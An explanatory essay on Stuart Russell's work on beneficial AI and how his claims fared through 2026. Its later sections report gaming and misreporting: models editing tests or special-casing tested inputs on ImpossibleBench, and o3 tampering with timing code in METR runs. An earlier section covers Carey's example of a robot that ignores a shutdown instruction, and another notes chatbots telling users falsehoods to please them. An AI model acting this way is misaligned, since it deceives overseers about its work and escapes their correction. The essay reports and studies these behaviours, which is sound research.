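Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. The centre and the Future of Life Institute supported both of these papers. According to the slides for Russell's January 2017 talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, the centre's purpose was to "reorient the general thrust of AI research". The slides also contain three "simple ideas" that became the principles of *Human Compatible*, with small changes of wording.

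One principle is that the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. This replaces the interview's idea of a robot that shares its owner's values. Shared values were not quite the right goal, because a robot that shared its owner's love of coffee would compete with the owner for it.

The machine must also start out uncertain about what those preferences are. In the interview, Russell could not say whether more intelligent machines would need better value functions. His answer under this principle is that nobody has to finish the value function. If the designers of the paperclip machine forget to specify how much everything else is worth, the machine treats those values as unknown and asks before using anything up. This works only if the machine assigns some probability to the forgotten things having value.

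Finally, human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences. Russell kept this idea from the interview almost unchanged, though behaviour now includes giving orders and reaching for the off switch. By 2020, researchers had run small demonstrations on real robots. Wolchover describes a two-armed robot at the University of Texas at Austin that watches somebody put a fork to the left of a plate. One example doesn't show whether forks belong to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table, but the robot learns the rule after a few.

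The proof that Russell hoped for changed too. The one he described in 2015 would have needed an exact definition of harm. His 2017 slides include a theorem that doesn't need one. It is that the human is better off with the robot than without it, as measured by the human's own reward function, whatever that is. The difficulty is instead in the assumptions about how people behave and what the robot initially considers possible, which Russell called "reasonable (if not strictly true)".

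### Rewards as evidence

In the interview, wire-heading, in which a machine tampers with its own score, was left as a problem that needed a difficult proof. By 2017 Russell thought that the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning was wrong on this point, because it treats the signal a machine receives as the reward itself. Giving a robot a score is a human action that provides evidence about what the person likes.

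Suppose a robot cooks dinner every night and its owner marks each meal out of ten. If the robot's objective is the mark, it does best by forcing the owner's finger onto the ten. But a forced ten is useless to a robot whose objective is the owner's enjoyment, because the owner would have pressed it whatever the meal was, so the robot learns nothing about what to cook tomorrow. Russell wrote on a slide that "hijacking the mechanism loses information." *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had made a similar proposal, in which an agent uses the reward signal to learn a utility function.

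This is a better answer than the proof Russell had asked for, because it removes the reason for tampering and not just the opportunity. But it depends on the robot knowing that a forced ten is not sincere. Russell also required the robot to serve the owner's original preferences, so that it would gain nothing by making the owner easier to please. However, people's preferences also change for good reasons, and a robot held to the original ones would keep cooking an adult the food they liked as a child.

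### Irrational people and wrong models

All of these results depend on inferring preferences from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone is not enough to do this. It describes a person as having a reward and a "planner", the process, biases included, that turns the reward into actions. An observer sees only the actions. If a woman makes coffee every morning, she may like coffee and plan well. She may also hate coffee and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would please her, or want nothing and make coffee by reflex.

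Watching her in a hotel helped with the noisy grinder, but it doesn't help here, because she might plan just as badly in the hotel. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. The reflex is about as simple as an explanation can be, and the perverse planner is hardly more complicated than the true one, since it only reverses both the reward and the planning. A robot that accepted the perverse explanation would take "stop" to mean "go on", so the off switch doesn't protect against this mistake.

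Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the robot needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about people's rewards or rationality that observation can't establish. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, accepted that irrationality is a problem and gave the example of a lost game of chess. A machine that assumed the loser was perfectly rational might conclude that she wanted to lose, so it has to take account of how people actually think. This is sensible, but people know that she wanted to win because they assume that chess players do, which is itself a normative assumption. Russell's approach is therefore compatible with the theorem, provided that people supply such assumptions rather than expecting the machine to find them in the data.

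*Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines how accurate the assumptions must be in the standard models of human behaviour. Conclusions drawn from the model of a perfectly rational person are very sensitive to error. Those drawn from the model in which people make random mistakes, and make serious ones less often, remain reliable under at least moderate error. But none of the standard models gives reliable conclusions if the discount factor, the number for how much less people care about later rewards, is wrong. For example, someone who skips the gym may not value health, or may value it but care little about next year. A robot that misjudges how much the person cares about next year will also misjudge how much they value health.

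Some ambiguity about the reward is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, works out which rewards are consistent with different kinds of data, and which uses of the reward this ambiguity affects. A robot that only has to decide whether to make coffee needs to know that coffee is better than no coffee. Whether coffee is worth 1 or 100 matters when the robot must weigh it against the risk of waking the baby.

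*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) made a more damaging criticism. In its example, the programmers make a sign error. An action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In one case in ten, the error makes the robot read the −50 as +54. The robot then believes that the action is worth at least 2 whatever the human wants, so it ignores her instruction to shut down. In 5% of games, it does this when the action is really worth −50, which amounts to an average loss of 2.5 across all games. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever she says.

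If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction, she can gain 0.9 on average. Even this fails if the robot can avoid situations where she can give the instruction. Carey called the off-switch theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button", since the button is meant for when something else has gone wrong.

One could make the robot unsure about the sign as well. Carey answered that designers would have to do the same for everything that might matter, which is far more than any computer can reason about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the problem of wrong models for future work. In 2022 Russell said that people are no worse off with such a robot, under certain assumptions about its starting probabilities. He stated the off-switch result without such assumptions, but Carey's example shows that it needs them too. Uncertainty makes a robot correctable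 about the things its designers knew to leave open, but a separate switch is still needed for the rest.

### Pinker's doubts

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that there was a problem to solve. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a recorded debate, he called stories like the paperclip machine self-refuting because they require engineers foolish enough to give an untested system one goal and control of the planet, and a supposedly intelligent system that ignores everything except that goal. He pointed out that cars have brakes as well as engines. He also quoted Russell's remark that nobody talks about building "bridges that don't fall down", because staying up is part of what a bridge is. Russell had used the comparison to describe what AI ought to become, but Pinker took it to describe ordinary engineering.

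Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference. A thousand goals still combine into one ranking of possible futures, and the ranking will omit things that nobody thought to list. No list of human values includes the colour of the sky, but people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. Testing can miss problems too. Intel tried its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault in its arithmetic circuits.

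He also described an exchange with Yann LeCun of Facebook, who had said that only extremely stupid people would deploy a powerful system with the wrong objective. Russell asked about click-through, the rate at which users click on what they are shown. LeCun answered that Facebook had dropped it years ago because it was the wrong objective. The exchange is good evidence that competent engineers make this mistake, but it is also some evidence for Pinker, since the company noticed and changed the objective.

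Pinker also complained that clever people were worrying about exotic disasters when climate change and pandemics were real. Russell did not think it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because there would probably be early warnings. He compared his work to nuclear safety, where engineers are expected to describe how a reactor could fail. That comparison justifies having some people work on the problem, but it doesn't show how many are needed. Russell also volunteered that his own proposal "has failure modes", one being that a machine might change people's preferences to suit itself.

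### Whose preferences?

Other critics thought that Russell wanted to give machines a single set of values, presumably his own. Gardels, who edits Noema Magazine, had written that the lack of universal agreement on the good life is an obstacle to alignment. Russell replied that nobody he knew in the field believed in one universal set of values to put into the machine. He had already addressed the objection in *Human Compatible*, where he explained that by "value" he meant what economists mean, the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise", and that he now preferred the word "preferences" to avoid the confusion. He wrote that a machine could keep a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth, and pointed out that Facebook already had more than two billion profiles.

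This answers the charge as the critics made it, but a machine with eight billion models still needs a rule for acting when they conflict. In the interview, Russell had suggested doing nothing in such cases. He now told Gardels that a simple machine could respect the plurality of values by maximising the sum of everyone's utilities. However, adding up utilities is itself a moral theory, and many people reject it.

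In Russell's own example, your right to life should "every time" outweigh somebody else's religious belief that requires killing you. Adding up preferences doesn't guarantee this, because enough believers with strong enough preferences would outweigh one victim. He would need to limit or discount some preferences, and somebody would have to decide which. In 2022, Russell still listed how to handle the preferences of evil people and how to compare different people's preferences among the open problems.

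## How the interview's claims have fared, 2020 to 2026

The AI systems that spread after 2020 are language models, and nobody built them as assistance games. Developers train a neural network to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, then adjust it to produce answers people like or work that passes automatic checks. Russell was talking about kitchen robots and programs that play Atari games, but five of his claims apply fairly directly to language models.

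### Learning values from text

Russell's suggestion that machines could learn human values from books and the web has held up well. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of everyday conduct and found a "promising but incomplete" ability to predict people's moral judgements. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could explain why a household robot shouldn't cook the cat for hungry children, Russell's example in the interview, and suggest what to feed them instead.

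Predicting text is not inverse reinforcement learning, though. It doesn't produce a reward function, and the same network can continue a murderer's diary as fluently as a nurse's. A later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a closer relative. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described a version of it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People compared answers to the same question, and a separate network learned to give each answer a score r such that

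P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

If A scores two points more than B, people should prefer A 88% of the time, which is also the probability that an owner who values coffee makes it. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score highly. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

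Russell's robot watches people pursue their own goals, whereas these raters only judge what the machine has written. If they can't tell that a confident answer is wrong, they may prefer it to an honest "I don't know", and confidence will then raise the score. Russell himself told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that chatbots learn to please their users and may tell them what they want to hear even when it is false, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026).

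The developers also treat the finished score as a fixed objective, which *Human Compatible* warned against. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted far from its earlier behaviour. This limits the damage a wrong score can do, but it does not train the model to find out what the raters meant.

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, started a long dispute about how much this progress matters. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued for years that human values are too complicated to write down and that a near miss could be disastrous. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 followed instructions and kept within moral limits fairly well. When asked how good or bad an outcome would be, it also gave roughly the answer an ordinary person would give. He concluded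 that people had something close to a written-down version of human values before anybody had built a superintelligence.

Barnett acknowledged that the institute had never denied that an advanced AI would understand human values. Its researchers replied that the hard part had always been building a machine that acts on that understanding in the right way, since a fraudster also understands what his victims care about. Barnett argued that specifying human values and getting a machine to act on them are separate problems, and that the first had turned out to be easier than the institute expected.

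Other critics objected that a good approximation may fail under a powerful search. A model might rate plans as a sensible person would, except that it wildly overrates one plan in 10,000. A planner that picks the highest-rated of ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of meeting an overrated one, but a planner that considers a million will meet about a hundred and pick one of them. This objection is close to Russell's old argument about omitted variables, and GPT-4's good behavior in ordinary conversation is little evidence against it. Russell's claim that text contains the information looks right, but his hope that a machine that got the basics right could not be very harmful has much less support.

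Russell also predicted a "values industry", and something like it now exists inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

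OpenAI's new document is based on faithfulness to intent, although writing down values for a machine to follow sounds like the mistake Russell described in 2019. Under it, models should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. This is close to an assistance game, where an order is evidence about preferences. The robot in the game defers because it is uncertain about those preferences, while a language model defers only if its training has worked. OpenAI also sets the outer limits on what users can ask for, so a company partly decides whose preferences count.

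### Exploiting the objective and tampering with the score

A machine can exploit a badly written objective, like the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt, or it can tamper with the system that scores it, which is called wire-heading. Researchers often use "reward hacking" for both, and language models now do both.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini tested for exploitation in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They took programming tasks with automatic tests and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. In one version of the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Models sometimes edited the tests, which is tampering, and sometimes left the tests alone and wrote code that treated the tested cases specially.

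METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, documented tampering in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). On a set of AI research tasks, OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs, or 30%. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7%. The rates may differ because the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. In one of those tasks, the model was supposed to make a program faster but interfered with the timing instead. The ability to edit files gives a software agent a means of tampering, which DQN lacked because it had no robot arm.

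METR also asked o3 ten times whether a solution of this kind matched the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. This suggests that a model's knowledge of human values isn't enough to make it act on them. But it doesn't show that o3 was pursuing reward in the way Russell described, since o3 received no reward during the tests. It more likely picked up the habit in training, where passing the checks earned reward.

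People may miss much of this behaviour. METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of records of AI agents at work, contains 103 cases in which a model tried, unprompted, to get around a task's constraints. It also contains 8,229 runs that METR presumed harmless without reading each one. METR's staff read a sample of these, and METR expects about 6% of the runs, or some 490, to be mislabelled. That is nearly five times the number of known cases, though some of the mislabelled runs will involve other faults, such as giving up early.

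NIST, the American standards agency, warned that cheating could become a larger threat to evaluations if more capable models are also better at finding ways to cheat. The latest figures don't show more capable models cheating more. In the 25 scenarios covered by Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, while the same company's more capable Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Developers can evidently reduce cheating a great deal, unless the best models have become better at hiding it. They have done so without adopting Russell's 2017 proposal to treat rewards as evidence, and still train models on the score itself.

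### The missing abilities

Programs improved in stages at *Montezuma's Revenge*, the key-and-door game on which DQN scored nothing. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues at OpenAI and the University of Edinburgh gave a program a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. One network turned each screen into a list of numbers by a fixed random rule, and a second network learned to predict those numbers. The second network predicted poorly on screens it had rarely seen, so the size of its error was used as the bonus. The program averaged about 8,000 points, more than an average human player.

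The program in *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) averaged over 43,000 points. It kept a list of the situations it had reached, went back to a promising one by restoring the saved game, and explored from there. The team then trained a network to repeat the best routes reliably. Returning to saved positions greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. If the key is 20 moves away and each move has eight options, random play needs about 10¹⁸ attempts. A program that can save its position after every five correct moves needs about 8⁵, or 32,768, attempts for each stretch and about 131,000 for all four. The real program needs more because it also saves many useless positions, but still far fewer than random play.

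Both programs solved Russell's test case by exploring better, without the abstract actions he thought it required, such as "unlock the door". *Go-Explore* also depended on saved game positions, which aren't available in a real kitchen.

Agents built on language models now do much longer jobs. The Remote Labor Index measures how often their work on real freelance projects is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The agent still falls short on most projects, but such a rise in about a year is remarkable.

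These agents do work with large steps. An agent with a design project may plan to read the brief, make a draft and check the draft against the brief, then work out the details of each step when it gets there. Russell had asked where such steps would come from if people didn't write them by hand. They seem to have come from manuals, recipes and project plans that people had already written. His diagnosis was therefore partly right, although he didn't mention this solution in the interview, where he named books and the web as a source of values but not of plans. Unlike his own planners, the agents have no true description of what each large step can achieve, so they can't prove in advance that a plan will work and have to check the results as they go.

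Russell has been less impressed by language models than by what developers added to them. In an interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), he said that people had seen language models as a way to predict the next word, never as a basis for intelligence, and that the models were reaching their limits. Later that year he said that reasoning models, which developers train with rewards for results that a program can verify, "in principle, have no formal limits" (quoted in Gardels, *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*).

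### Proofs of safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a May 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Russell, develops his hope for a proof further. It proposes that an AI system should come with three things. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The certificate may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

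For example, suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. In the world model, one unit lowers a patient's blood sugar by between 1 and 3 points, and the specification requires that the level never fall below 4. If the patient is at 10, the verifier can approve at most two units, because 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. This check doesn't depend on how the AI chose the dose, so the AI can be a neural network that nobody understands. But if this patient is unusually sensitive and each unit lowers the level by 4 points, two units will bring it down to 2. The certificate will have been correct given the world model, but it won't have protected the patient.

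Andrew Dickson made roughly this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about a model, and Dickson argued that nobody has models or measurements of things like the human body good enough for strong guarantees. One answer is Russell's old solution for aircraft, which is to make the model more conservative. If each unit might lower the level by 6 points, the verifier approves only one, which is safer but may leave the patient untreated. This approach seems promising where wide safety margins still allow useful work, but it is hard to see what the margins would be for a system that advises millions of people.

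The British research agency ARIA committed £59 million to a programme on this approach, under Dalrymple's direction. Eleven years after the interview, Russell told Handelsblatt that there were now first answers and a theoretical framework for building AI that provably benefits people. The leading models of 2026 come with test results and published rules of conduct, but no proof that their general behaviour benefits people.

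Proofs have meanwhile become much easier to produce. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so people only have to make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines, too many for anyone to read carefully, to 76,000.

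Stating what to prove is easy for the Riemann hypothesis, which takes one sentence and has meant the same thing since 1859. For a household robot, it requires defining harm, which is still an unsolved problem. Making proofs easier to produce would help a great deal with an insulin pump, because a doctor can write the specification. It would also let people prove more quickly that the robot meets the wrong specification.

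### From research to regulation

In his 2014 comment on Edge, Russell wrote that no one in the field was calling for regulation of basic research. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. His reason, quoted in Sharma (2025), was that a pause would let regulation catch up, because the technology moves fast and governments move slowly. In July 2023 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) lists basic safety requirements among his proposals.

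In October 2025 he went further and signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him as saying, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He called it a requirement for adequate safety measures in a technology that, according to its developers, might well cause human extinction. The conditions make it different from a permanent ban. But the statement covers development as well as sale, so it would stop a laboratory from building such a system only to study it. Such a prohibition is at least close to the regulation he had opposed in 2014.

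His main reason for the change seems to be time. In a podcast that Gardels describes, Russell distinguished the moment when people lose control of AI from an earlier one, after which too little time remains to solve the control problem. He said that most of the people he talks to think the earlier moment has passed. If they are right, research alone would finish too late. One company also cannot stop by itself, because its investors would replace the chief executive and its competitors would carry on. Russell said that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both said they would like to stop if everyone else did. Another chief executive had told him that governments would not step in before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

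In February 2026, at the time of an AI summit in New Delhi, Russell asked governments to pull the brakes on the AI arms race (Forster, 2026, *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). One might therefore have expected him to welcome *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which the head of Anthropic argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Amodei compared this to a Formula One safety car, which slows the race without stopping it.

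Russell thought this was the wrong comparison. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports him saying that a new aeroplane enters service only when it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if this takes more than a year. That is quite different from releasing a new model every year and hoping to finish the tests in time. Slowing down gives researchers more time but doesn't make the release depend on what they find, as certification does.

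Andrew Ng, who co-wrote a paper with Russell in 2000, called the pause proposed in 2023 a terrible idea. He wrote on Twitter that better models would help people in education and health care, that no pause could work unless governments imposed it, and that letting governments halt technologies they don't understand would set a bad precedent. Russell agrees that companies won't stop unless governments make them, but concludes that governments should step in. The harm from delay is a serious objection, and Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, feels it too.

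Other opponents worry about who would gain. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but doesn't want it used as an excuse to entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with China. President Trump is concerned instead that the United States could lose ground. He resisted calls for a slowdown in September (Kahn, 2026, *Push for AI regulation mounts*), and Reuters reported that he told reporters in November he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China. A bill described in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) would go further than the statement Russell signed, by banning superintelligence permanently and creating a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

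Certification is also technically difficult. Aviation authorities know what an aeroplane is for and have studied how aeroplanes fail, whereas a regulator of general-purpose AI would have to decide what to test for, which is again the problem of specification. Russell still does research in this area, and *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists him on the steering committee of an international report on AI safety.

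A certificate would do little about models that anyone can download and alter. In the ERR interview, Russell said that within a year such models could pose a threat comparable to arming billions of people, because users can remove the safeguards and might use the models to create biological weapons. Since nobody can recall software once it has spread, he suggested building a security lock that users cannot remove into the chips that run it. According to Daily Baltic, he again proposed in the same interview that AI systems should remain uncertain about their goals, and added that when they lack information they should put humanity's interests ahead of the user's.
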